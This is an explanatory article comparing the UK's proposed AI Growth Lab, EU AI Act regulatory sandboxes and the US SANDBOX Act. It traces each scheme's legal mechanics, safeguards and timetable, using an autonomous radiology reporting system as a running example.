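# The UK AI Growth Lab compared with EU AI Act sandboxes, the US SANDBOX Act and similar schemes

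## What a regulatory sandbox is, and what the UK proposes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product for a limited time under regulators' supervision. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened a sandbox for financial technology that became the model for later schemes. Governments in the EU, the United States, Japan, Estonia and Singapore have since announced or set up some form of sandbox for artificial intelligence.

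Legislators wrote many existing rules assuming that a person does the work or that a product stays the same once it is on sale. Those rules are a poor fit for an AI system that reads medical scans, or one that its developer updates every month, and revising them can take years. A sandbox lets regulators watch such a product in use before anyone decides whether to remove a rule, but this is difficult when the rule protects people, as it often does.

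AI sandboxes differ in how they treat existing law. The UK government proposes to suspend specified rules for a whole class of trials. The EU leaves its AI Act in force and offers companies guidance and protection from fines. A bill from US senator Ted Cruz would let individual companies apply for exemptions from particular rules.

### Advice, protection from penalties and changed rules

In an advisory sandbox, the mildest form, regulators explain how existing rules apply to a product but do not change them. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says most UK sandboxes work this way and proposes a stronger form.

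A regulator can also offer protection from penalties. A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise conduct that meets set conditions. A letter of comfort is a looser assurance to a particular firm that the regulator does not expect to act against it. Both leave the rule in force, and they might not bind a court or another regulator.

A statutory sandbox goes further because it rests on a legal power to modify rules for participants or to disapply them, which means temporarily exempting certain people or activities from a rule. If a company's product is plainly unlawful, this is the only form of help that makes it lawful. Advice can only confirm the problem, and under a safe harbour the company is still in breach, although the regulator has consented.

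The UK government uses the term more narrowly. Its July 2026 guidance for companies, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), uses "regulatory sandbox" only for schemes that modify or disapply rules, and contrasts these with advisory schemes.

### How a statutory trial would work

DSIT proposed the AI Growth Lab in a call for evidence, an early consultation that ran from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026. The sandbox would be open to every sector of the economy. DSIT argued for it partly on claims that sandboxes bring products to market 40% faster and bring participants 6.6 times more investment. The guidance of July 2026 sets out the stages from a company's point of view, and the two documents together make their order fairly clear.

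DSIT's clearest example of a legal barrier to AI comes from hospitals. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations protect patients from unnecessary X-rays and CT scans. A trained professional must justify each exposure by judging that the expected clinical benefit outweighs the radiation risk. As DSIT describes them, the Regulations also create three legally accountable roles, and an identifiable, registered healthcare professional must fill each one. These roles cover interpreting scans and reporting the results. Software cannot be the "practitioner" or "operator" that the Regulations require, because it is not a registered professional and cannot be held legally accountable.

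Since a 2024 amendment, the Regulations have allowed hospitals to use AI to assist clinicians, for example by flagging a possible abnormality or drafting a preliminary report, provided that a human takes legal responsibility for the final reading. A hospital that let a system issue reports without a human check would breach the Regulations, however accurate the system was, and advice from regulators could not change that. DSIT thinks some models will probably match or surpass human accuracy in radiology. It argues that once such a model has been properly validated, the law should stop requiring overstretched clinicians to double-check it.

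The next stage is for Parliament to pass an Act giving ministers a general power to create sandboxes. Ministers would then set up each sandbox through secondary legislation, which they make under powers granted by an Act and which receives less scrutiny than the Act itself. Each piece of secondary legislation would cover one kind of innovation, such as AI for planning assessments or autonomous robots in advanced manufacturing, specify the sectoral rules it modified, and run for a limited time. In the radiology case, it might waive the need for a registered professional to report chest X-rays in trials inside the sandbox. The Lab would cover areas of regulation reserved to Westminster, and the government hopes to work with the administrations in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on devolved areas.

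Companies apply only at this point. Each sandbox would have its own eligibility rules, and successful applicants would agree the trial's scope and safeguards before starting. DSIT proposes to put these terms into a licence, with monitoring and restrictions tailored to the innovation. Much of the protection would therefore come from the licence rather than the instrument. A radiology licence could, for instance, limit the system to one type of scan or require radiologists to re-read a random sample of its reports. A hospital without a licence would remain subject to the ordinary Regulations.

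The trial then runs in the live market, in this example on real patients. Supervisors could pause or end it at any time. Rules that the sandbox had not modified would apply in full, and regulators would enforce them as usual. The software would presumably still need to meet the separate rules on medical devices. People harmed in a trial would keep their ordinary rights to redress under consumer law, contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence). A patient whose tumour the system missed could still sue, but DSIT did not address whether she should sue the hospital or the developer, or how a court would assess the care taken when no professional had looked at the image.

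The government would use evidence collected by supervisors during the trial to decide whether to seek a permanent change in the rule. DSIT was considering a power to make that change by secondary legislation as well. It wanted to avoid a "cliff-edge", where a company has to withdraw a working product on the day its trial ends. A permanent change would apply to every business in the country, including competitors that took no part in the trial. It is still unclear how a participant would operate between the end of its trial and the change in the law.

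The order of these stages distinguishes the sandbox from a waiver system. In *Regulatory sandboxes*, "Government legislates for sandbox" is the second step and "Businesses apply" is the third, so the rule changes first, in general terms, and companies then apply to join. Under a waiver system, one named applicant first asks for permission not to follow a particular rule, and officials then decide on that request.

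Changing the rule first lets rival firms apply on the same terms and gives Parliament a text that describes the change. It also takes time. A start-up whose product fits no existing sandbox must first persuade a minister to create one, then wait for the instrument, then apply. DSIT complained that ordinary reform takes years, and a sandbox instrument, though quicker, is still legislation. The first sandboxes would go to applications that fit the government's industrial and AI strategies and have large potential for growth.

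DSIT left open who would run the Lab and described two models. In the first, central government operates a single Lab with one point of entry, and sectoral regulators sit on an oversight committee that helps to design and monitor the trials. The department expected this to suit new fields and products that cut across sectors, partly because the Lab could draw on the government's AI Security Institute for knowledge of advanced systems. In the second, a lead regulator runs each sandbox within its existing remit, and heads a consortium if several regulators have an interest. That would suit heavily regulated sectors where the regulator already has the specialist knowledge. Radiology looks like such a case, although its radiation rules and device rules are separate bodies of law.

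In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT, the department that wrote the proposal. It moved responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and distributed DSIT's other functions among other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office did not say which department would take over the AI Growth Lab. The business department is responsible for the legislation, so the central model would now split AI expertise and legal powers between different parts of government.

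### The red lines

Some protections, which DSIT calls "red lines", could not be changed in any sandbox. DSIT proposes that legislation should list both the rules that ministers could modify and those they never could. Its intended red lines are consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights.

On a plain reading, DSIT's red line rules out its own radiology example. DSIT describes the medical exposure Regulations as laws designed to protect patients, and the requirement that a registered professional answer for the reading of a scan is hard to see as anything other than a safety provision.

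There are two ways round this, and both have problems. One is to split the Regulations, so that a sandbox could leave the decision to scan with a human and modify only the rule on reporting. The argument would be that the reporting rule is not a safety rule, because the Regulations are mainly meant to limit radiation and the patient has already had the dose by the time anyone reads the image. But the reporting rule also protects patients, since a missed tumour harms them and a poor reading can lead to a second scan and a second dose.

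The other way is to treat the red line as a required level of safety instead of a particular rule. The human check is then one means of reaching that level, and the trial tests whether software can reach it too. This fits DSIT's talk of identifying rules that the government can update "without compromising protections", and it is probably what officials have in mind. But while a court can apply a list of untouchable rules, a required level of safety means somebody must judge for each sandbox whether the substitute is good enough, before the trial has produced its evidence. Unless the Act gives that judgement to someone else, it will fall to the minister who wants the sandbox.

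Financial advice raises the same difficulty. In a footnote, DSIT cites independent financial advisers' duty to explain their recommendations as an example of a rule that holds AI back, since complex models often cannot meet it. A customer might well regard that duty as a consumer protection, which is also on the list.

The government's wording on the red lines has changed. DSIT's survey question about them gave human rights, consumer rights and redress, workers' protection and intellectual property as examples, but not safety. *Regulatory sandboxes*, published nine months later, has no list, only a commitment to "maintaining standards and protections". The government may not have dropped safety as a red line, but until there is a Bill, it is unclear whether the radiology example would be permitted.

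### The Lab that already exists

An advisory version of the AI Growth Lab is nevertheless running. The government launched it on 8 June 2026, with legal services as the first sector, and announced it in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. It gave strong industry demand as a reason for choosing legal services, citing responses to DSIT's call for evidence. The advice comes from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers (which regulates specialist property lawyers), the Legal Services Board (which oversees the legal regulators) and the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law).

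The advisory Lab has none of the powers described above. Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* reported that the Ministry of Justice told applicants it "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law". Taking part is not approval or authorisation. The entry on the government's grants website, *AI Growth Lab*, also rules out funding, a safe harbour and letters of comfort. Of the three kinds of help, participants get only advice.

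That can still help when a firm is unsure what the rules require, rather than prohibited from acting. In one illustration from the government's *AI Growth Lab case studies*, a law firm builds a tool for conveyancing and family law that draws on its current and past client files. The firm wants to know what it must do before training the system on client data. It has read each regulator's guidance but cannot tell how the requirements fit together or in what order to deal with them. Through the Lab, it can ask the regulators together. The regulators hope to discover unintended barriers in their own rules, and any barrier they find could later become the starting point for a statutory sandbox.

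Applications opened on 3 August 2026 and closed on 27 September. Legal Futures reported that the Ministry of Justice planned to choose around a dozen ideas and take them through a process lasting about nine months. *AI Growth Lab* says the awards were due on 30 October, with work starting at the beginning of November and the scheme closing on 30 July 2027. By early December the government did not appear to have named the participants.

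### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The statutory version depends on a bill that Parliament has not passed. The King announced 37 bills on 13 May 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Knowledge Notes* (2026). The background notes, *The King's Speech* (2026), include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create sandbox powers across the whole economy. The July guidance mentions medicines and autonomous shipping as uses alongside AI, and presents the AI Growth Lab as the way to bring regulators together on AI products that fall under more than one regulator.

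In June the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that the legislation would follow in autumn 2026, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. On 7 September her successor, John Healey, promised in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers would be "ready to deploy next year". The announcement suggests using them for innovative treatments, delivery robots, defence technologies and autonomous vessels, but does not mention the AI Growth Lab by name. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026), published on 25 November, still described the Bill as "proposed", and the government does not seem to have introduced it by then.

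The timetable is tight because, for a radiology trial to start in 2027, Parliament would have to pass the Act, ministers would have to make an instrument under it, and companies would have to apply for and obtain licences, all within about a year. For now, most of the public information about the statutory Lab comes from a consultation paper and a short pamphlet for businesses.

### Objections, and the government's answers

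The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, has questioned whether the lawyers the Lab is meant to help need different rules. In *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility*, it pointed out that two-thirds of lawyers already use AI tools. It argued that uncertainty about data security, oversight and liability holds them back, and that they need practical guidance on the existing rules. It also wanted current regulation to stay in place, including for work that the law reserves to authorised lawyers.

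The advisory Lab is in effect a concession on this point, because it offers legal services the clarity the Law Society asked for without changing the law. The objection is weaker in radiology, where hospitals know what the rule requires and the rule itself is the obstacle. A sensible programme would separate barriers caused by unclear law from those caused by legal prohibitions, and use statutory powers only for the prohibitions.

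The proposal also raises a constitutional concern, because ministers could suspend rules by secondary legislation and perhaps, after a trial, rewrite them permanently in the same way. Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but cannot amend it. If the power extended to rules in Acts of Parliament, it would be a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers alter primary legislation without a new Act. DSIT says permanent changes would receive "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny", which could mean many different procedures. It asked respondents whether they wanted parliamentary scrutiny of each modification, a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts, or public reporting. It also asked whether a successful pilot would justify streamlined powers, and said in the same question that the existing process takes "considerably longer".

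The political mood since then has favoured speed. In the announcement that promised the sandbox powers for 2027, HM Treasury also said ministers had been told that public consultation is not always necessary. It did not link that statement to the sandboxes, and the Bill may still require consultation before each one. If it does not, the people with most to lose from a rule's suspension could first hear of it when the instrument is already before Parliament.

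The government proposes to protect patients and customers in live trials through close supervision, the power to stop a trial, and redress that stays intact. The first two are real safeguards if the supervisors are competent and see the data quickly. Redress compensates someone only after the harm, and a patient may not learn for years that a scan showed something the software missed. The government did not propose, in either the call for evidence or the July guidance, to ask patients or customers for consent before including them in a trial. That is a notable gap for radiology, because medical research ordinarily starts from consent.

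Some critics think the Bill is too timid. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* largely accepts the government's diagnosis that the regulatory system is complex, risk-averse and slow to adapt, but judges one of the Bill's two main proposals "probably necessary but not sufficient" and expects the other to do more harm than good. The writer declares an interest, having spent three years working on proposals for a broader Regulators Bill. A sandbox deals with one rule at a time, and only in areas a minister has chosen to examine. It does little to change how regulators behave elsewhere, which is where most companies will continue to deal with them.

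## EU AI Act sandboxes, where the rules stay in force

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, education or law enforcement and AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. Some other systems must meet transparency requirements, but most AI systems face almost no requirements under the Act.

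Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must show that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. This check is called a conformity assessment, and for some products an independent certifier, or "notified body", carries it out. The Act's sandboxes are mainly meant to help providers prepare for this assessment, and they do not change the requirements.

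### What happens in an Article 57 sandbox

Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox. A state may run its own, share one with other states, or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. Companies take part voluntarily.

A trial starts with a sandbox plan, in which the company and the national authority agree the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The sandbox covers only the period before a system goes on the market or into service. The plan may include tests in real-world conditions, in which case the company and the authority must agree specific safeguards for the people affected.

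During the trial, the authority explains what the Act requires and helps the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must involve the data protection authority if the system processes personal data, and any other regulator whose remit covers the system. The company must mitigate any significant risks found. If it cannot do so effectively, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act.

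Article 57 also directs authorities to use their discretion to support innovation. This may lead an authority to apply a rule more leniently, but only where the law already gives it discretion.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities and results. On request, it also gives written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. According to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, certifiers (known as notified bodies) and market regulators must take these documents "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The documents do not certify the product, and a notified body that disagrees with the sandbox authority can still refuse to approve it.

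The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. Other firms will learn mainly from the annual reports, or abstracts of them, that authorities must publish. A trial also ends less abruptly than under the UK proposal, because no rule was suspended and so none returns. But the company still has to pass the ordinary assessment before it can sell the system.

### Fines and liability

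A company in the sandbox remains liable under EU and national law for any damage its experiment causes to third parties. It does not face administrative fines for breaching the AI Act as long as it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This safe harbour is written into legislation, so it is firmer than a letter of comfort from a single regulator.

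The protection can extend to other laws, but only if the authority responsible for the other law was actively involved in supervising the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance. A data protection authority, for example, could still fine the company under data protection law for the trial unless it had done both.

Article 57 mentions only administrative fines, so it does not rule out criminal penalties, professional discipline or an order to stop. Its conditions apply to "prospective providers", and it does not mention deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. A hospital can join a developer's application as a partner, but it is unclear how far the protection would cover the hospital.

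The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that some critics expect continuing liability to deter developers. Removing liability would be worse, because an injured patient would then bear the loss from somebody else's experiment. The UK proposal also keeps ordinary redress.

### Admission, fees and personal data

Article 58 requires the Commission to set detailed sandbox rules in an implementing act, a form of EU secondary legislation, and specifies much of their content. Under the amended version in Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*, sandboxes must be open to any provider that meets fair and transparent criteria. Authorities must decide on applications within three months. Access is free for small and medium-sized firms, except for exceptional costs that authorities may recover. The length of a trial depends on the project's scale and complexity, and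 the authority can extend it.

An AI company in the EU therefore does not have to wait for a minister to create a sandbox for its kind of product, as a British company would. Taking part in one country's sandbox must also have the same legal effects across the Union. This is convenient for companies, but Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, warns that some authorities may have more resources than others and that providers might deliberately choose the less stringent sandboxes.

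EU data protection law still applies inside a sandbox, with a limited exception in Article 59, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains. The exception lets participants develop, train and test AI using personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose, if the AI serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health. They may use the data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. They must keep it in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards, and the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned.

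Of the provisions for EU sandboxes, Article 59 comes closest to changing a rule. A developer could use it to train a scan-reading system on a hospital's archived scans, but not to report on current patients' scans.

### The Digital Omnibus and the missing implementing act

The AI Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have their sandboxes running. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amending the Act, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the old deadline, which most member states would have missed.

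The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the old timetable, the sandboxes and the first of these duties would have started on the same day. Now even a company whose national sandbox opens at the deadline will have four months to use it before the duties apply to a hiring tool, and a year before they apply to a medical device. Until then, the protection from fines matters less, because nobody can be fined for breaching a duty that does not yet apply.

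According to the law firm CMS, the Commission had also proposed an EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office would run from 2028. The adopted text allows the Office to establish one but does not require it to, and sets no date. The sandbox would cover only systems that the Office supervises, mainly products built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's own developer, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. AI related to medical devices is excluded. Smaller companies would get priority access, but few of them build their own general-purpose models or run very large platforms.

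Companies can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, and the Omnibus extended this option to AI in medical devices and several other regulated products. For a further group that includes cars and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets member states create their own testing frameworks. These tests must comply with the law for the sector, but the article also provides that sectoral requirements shall not affect its application "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". The two provisions are hard to reconcile fully. The second looks like a narrow power to disapply sectoral rules, but it does not cover medical devices.

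The European Commission published a draft of the implementing act, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025, but does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, the draft would let authorities recover costs from larger companies. The Omnibus has since added topics that the act must cover, including sandbox governance and the role of data protection authorities. Marcelin pointed out in April that member states were having to design sandboxes and recruit and train staff without the common rules. They still seem to be in that position eight months before the new deadline.

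### Spain's pilot

*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reported that only Spain had a working AI Act sandbox in August 2025. According to Marcelin's account of the figures, five other member states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had not announced any plans, which leaves one of the 27 unaccounted for. The Regulatory Review still reported only one working sandbox in May 2026, though it may have relied on the same count. Others may have opened since.

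The number of sandboxes also depends on what counts as one. Luxembourg's data protection authority already runs a sandbox that focuses on legal guidance, according to *Unlocking Innovation*, an overview of national schemes. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a simulated sandbox among its pilot projects in *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

Spain's government created the legal basis for its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU had finished negotiating the AI Act, so that companies could try out compliance with the draft requirements. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet bind anyone, so companies were practising compliance, and protection from fines under the Act can hardly have been what attracted them.

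The main result so far is a set of guidelines on complying with the Act, which AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, based on the pilot and published in December 2025. They are useful to companies that never took part, which suggests that the sandbox is a good way for regulators to learn. Marcelin does not report whether any of the 12 systems reached the market sooner or had an easier conformity assessment, the benefits that Article 57 offers participants. Twelve systems would also be a small sample for judging those benefits.

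### The radiology example under EU law

Suppose the developer of an AI system that reports on scans without a human check applies to an EU sandbox. EU law generally treats software that makes diagnoses from scans as a medical device, and joining the sandbox does not exempt it from certification as one. Under the Omnibus, the provider follows the conformity procedure in the medical-device rules, and that same procedure also covers the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

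A trial of the software on patients before certification would normally fall under the EU's rules on clinical investigations of devices, which require ethical review and the patient's informed consent. The Omnibus leaves other EU and national law on real-world testing intact. The EU position on consent is therefore clearer than the UK proposal.

The human check itself comes from radiation-protection law. The UK Regulations that prevent autonomous reporting implemented an EU directive, 2013/59/Euratom, which still binds the member states. The directive requires a practitioner, who must be a doctor, dentist or other entitled health professional, to take clinical responsibility for every medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of its outcome. National law determines which professionals qualify, but software is not a health professional in any member state.

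An AI sandbox authority cannot waive the requirement that a practitioner be responsible for the reading. If the national radiation regulator joined the trial, Article 57 might protect participants from its fines. But that protection depends on the regulator giving guidance on how to comply, and the guidance would have to uphold the same requirement.

An EU sandbox could host a trial in which the software reads each scan alongside a radiologist, who remains responsible for the report. The developer would get a comparison of the two sets of readings and an exit report to show its certifier. Even if the software proved more accurate than the radiologists, the hospital would still need them until the EU and the member state changed the law. The authority could not change the law itself, but it could recommend changes in its annual report, at least to EU law that it supervised within the sandbox.

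### Whether companies gain enough

This is the scheme's main weakness for companies. A participant has to negotiate a plan, show an unfinished product to the authorities that may later police it, and accept liability for any harm. At the end it faces the same law as a competitor that stayed away. Ahern lists attractiveness to providers as one of the three main challenges for the sandboxes, along with capacity and coordination. Free entry may not be enough for small firms. The critics in The Regulatory Review doubt that these firms have the legal expertise to handle the application and the supervision that follows.

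Uncertainty about how to comply is also costly for developers. The AI Act's requirements are broad, and the Omnibus acknowledges that the technical standards meant to make them concrete are late. A developer of a recruitment tool may be willing to comply but not know how much testing for bias is enough. Early guidance from the authority, and a record of compliance that regulators in 27 countries must recognise, could save the developer from building the wrong thing.

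That answer works well for the recruitment tool but poorly for autonomous radiology, where the developer already knows what the law forbids. Even for the recruitment tool, the benefit depends largely on how much an exit report shortens the conformity assessment, and there will be little evidence on that before the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027.

### Exemptions outside the AI Act

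The EU has also begun to encourage sandboxes that relax rules. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general, alongside a European Innovation Act. The press release, reproduced in the Norwegian database Europalov, describes a common framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. Member states agreed the text within three months. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (4 December 2026), the Council said that temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements can apply within a sandbox.

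The Recommendation, which is not binding, calls for national rules on who can take part, how participants are liable and how a product can move to the market afterwards. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and encourages sandboxes that cross borders.

Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, thinks the proposal matters more than it seems to, calling it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification" that could help build a shared European innovation culture. The idea is plausible because if several countries suspend similar national rules, collect comparable results and find that nothing goes wrong, the case for keeping those rules weakens without anyone first having to negotiate a reform in Brussels.

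It has limits, though. A member state can suspend its own rules, but it can suspend EU law only where that law allows it, so the requirement for a practitioner in radiology would stay in force. A government can also ignore a recommendation it dislikes.

Exemptions are optional for national governments in the EU, but they are the purpose of the UK's proposed statutory Lab. Member states must set up AI sandboxes, which mainly help companies comply with the AI Act. The UK has no equivalent law, and its Lab would suspend older rules for particular sectors. A British company currently gets less legal protection than a participant in an Article 57 sandbox, because the advisory Lab offers no safe harbour. If the Regulating for Growth Bill passes and ministers use the powers, the company could get more protection, because the suspended rule would not apply to it.

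## The US SANDBOX Act, where companies ask for waivers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. AI companies there mostly face state laws and older federal rules on matters such as medical devices, lending and vehicles. On 10 September 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that would let companies ask for waivers from some of the federal rules. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), numbered S. 2750, would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and does not regulate any industry, in charge of the programme. Congress has not passed the bill.

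### What a waiver could reach

A company could ask for the waiver or modification of any "covered provision". The bill bases its definition of this term on the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress strike down new regulations. That definition covers most general rules made by federal agencies, but excludes rules for particular parties, rules on agency management and staff, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders. The bill adds guidance, bulletins, published answers to frequently asked questions, and rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write.

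An Act of Congress is not a covered provision, so it cannot be waived. The National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing S. 2750* describes the bill as allowing "waivers of federal law", which is accurate only if "law" means regulations. But excluding statutes protects less than it might seem to, because Congress often enacts a short duty and leaves the substance to an agency, and a company excused from the agency's rule may have little left to obey.

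*Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes several requests that business groups have already sent to OSTP. How much a waiver would help them depends on whether the duty is in guidance or in a statute. Business Roundtable wanted to keep 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models from applying to generative AI, and a waiver could do that because guidance is covered. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit, since some models are hard to explain. A waiver would achieve less there, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to reasons.

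### How an application would proceed

For example, a developer of software that reads medical scans might want a waiver from rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. The developer must be subject to US jurisdiction and have a US business, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing its agreement. It applies to OSTP, listing each rule it wants waived, why, and for how long. It also discloses any criminal convictions of the company, its directors or its senior managers.

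The application must also describe a benefit, such as helping consumers or making the applicant's own business more efficient, so almost any commercial product would qualify. The applicant then lists the foreseeable risks, says how it would reduce them and argues that the benefits outweigh them. OSTP may help with this and suggest rules that the applicant could ask to have waived.

OSTP has 14 days to send the application to each agency concerned. The agency must consult industry and technical experts and decide within 90 days, though it may request one 30-day extension. If it misses the deadline, OSTP must presume that the agency does not object and can proceed.

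An agency's silence would also weaken the safeguards. The company's agreement must address the risks described in the agency's record of its decision, and the company's public warnings draw on the same record. If the agency never files that record, the bill does not specify where the agreement or the warnings should get their list of risks.

An agency can refuse a waiver only because of a risk to health and safety, of economic damage, or of unfair or deceptive trade practices. It must explain how the waiver could cause the harm, how likely that is, and why it could not approve part of the application or an amended version. If changes would satisfy the agency, the applicant has 60 days to make them and the agency has up to 60 days to reconsider the application.

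The bill defines some of these risks narrowly. A health and safety risk must be "likely" to cause bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on health. Economic damage means tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. That hardly describes savings lost through bad automated advice, although the law on unfair practices might cover some such cases. Discrimination, loss of privacy and pollution are not grounds for refusal on their own.

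A developer that the FDA turned down could appeal to the director of OSTP, who would have 60 days to decide whether the developer had answered the agency's concerns. If he decided it had, he would approve the application and explain why in writing. He could overrule independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission in the same way. The bill lists which decisions count as final, so that companies and others can challenge them in court, but the list does not clearly include the director's ruling on an appeal. Courts might still review that ruling under general administrative law.

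The director can also apply for a waiver without a request from a company. If the agency refuses, he prepares a statement in reply and then rules on it. Kraus points out that OSTP therefore decides its own appeal. The director must publish any waiver he obtains, and any company can then apply to use it.

No waiver takes effect until the company signs an agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. OSTP has 45 days to supply the text of the agreement. A company could therefore get a waiver in about five months if the agency does not respond to its application, or in seven or eight months if the agency refuses and the company appeals at once. The bill does not specify what happens if OSTP overrules an agency head who then declines to sign.

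### During the trial

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can request four renewals, for a total of ten years. OSTP must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach. The agency responsible for the rule has no vote. Sophie Tomlinson of the Datasphere Initiative, a research group on data governance, said in Roll Call's *Cruz ‘sandbox’ plan for AI draws support, detractors* that most sandboxes run for six months to a year. She added that the US programme would not cap the number of participants.

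The company must report to OSTP at the start, middle and end of the term, and must report any harmful incident within 72 hours of it happening. That deadline is suitable when a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, but makes little sense when software misses a tumour that a doctor finds two years later.

The company must also tell consumers, on a public website or by similar means, that it is taking part, that the product may not work as intended and that it remains liable for harm. It does not have to notify each person or obtain consent, so a patient who does not know that the software is reading her scan would have no reason to look for the notice.

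Consumers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction. Agencies cannot fine or prosecute the company for breaching the waived rule while it complies with its agreement, but it can still be prosecuted for other crimes. The patient could still sue over a missed tumour, although negligence might be harder to prove if the waived rule would have helped her case. The bill does not expressly protect employees or competitors in the same way.

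The SANDBOX Act's provisions for stopping a trial are weaker than those in the UK proposal or the EU's AI Act. The director can revoke a waiver if the company breaks its agreement, but must first give it at least 30 days to correct the breach. The Act contains no express power to stop a trial immediately because a product is hurting people. An agency would have to rely on powers in other statutes, such as the FDA's power to order a recall, or on a stopping condition already in the agreement.

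### From a waiver to permanent repeal

When a waiver's term ends, the ordinary rules apply again unless they have been amended or repealed. OSTP must report to Congress every year on the companies admitted, the rules waived, the number of consumers affected and any harm to the public. Each May it must also send a separate "special message" recommending which rules to amend or repeal because companies have operated safely without them.

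The message must also list any covered provision that the director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason", and explain why Congress should amend or repeal the rules that agencies refused to waive. These requirements weaken the message's link to evidence from trials.

Congress could then repeal or amend the listed rules by joint resolution. A committee that had not acted within 10 legislative days would lose control of the resolution. Kraus reads the procedure as needing only simple majorities, with no filibuster (prolonged Senate debate, which usually takes 60 votes to end). The full text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* is less clear, because it bars filibusters of the motion to take up a resolution but sets no limit on Senate debate on the resolution itself. House debate is limited to two hours. The programme would end 12 years after OSTP set it up, but any repeal would be permanent.

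### Supporters and critics

Cruz's main argument is competition with China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he warned that a Chinese victory in AI could bring a world order based on surveillance and coercion. That supports faster AI development in general but does little to show that waivers are the way to achieve it. Amy Bos of NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Amazon and Google, made the more practical argument to Roll Call that decades-old rules written for a world without AI can block useful products. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* lists healthcare and education among the sectors that could benefit and notes that participants would face added oversight and reporting.

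Cruz has also insisted that the sandbox is not a free pass. IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership* quotes him as saying, "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." This is true of statutes, state law and ordinary negligence, but not of a waived rule, because a waiver lets its holder do what the rule forbids everyone else to do.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to the White House's power to override agency heads, as Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reported. The American Prospect quoted the group as saying "Public safety should never be made optional". That overstates the point, because agencies can refuse a waiver on safety grounds. But they must weigh safety against benefits that include the applicant's own efficiency, and OSTP can then disagree with their decision.

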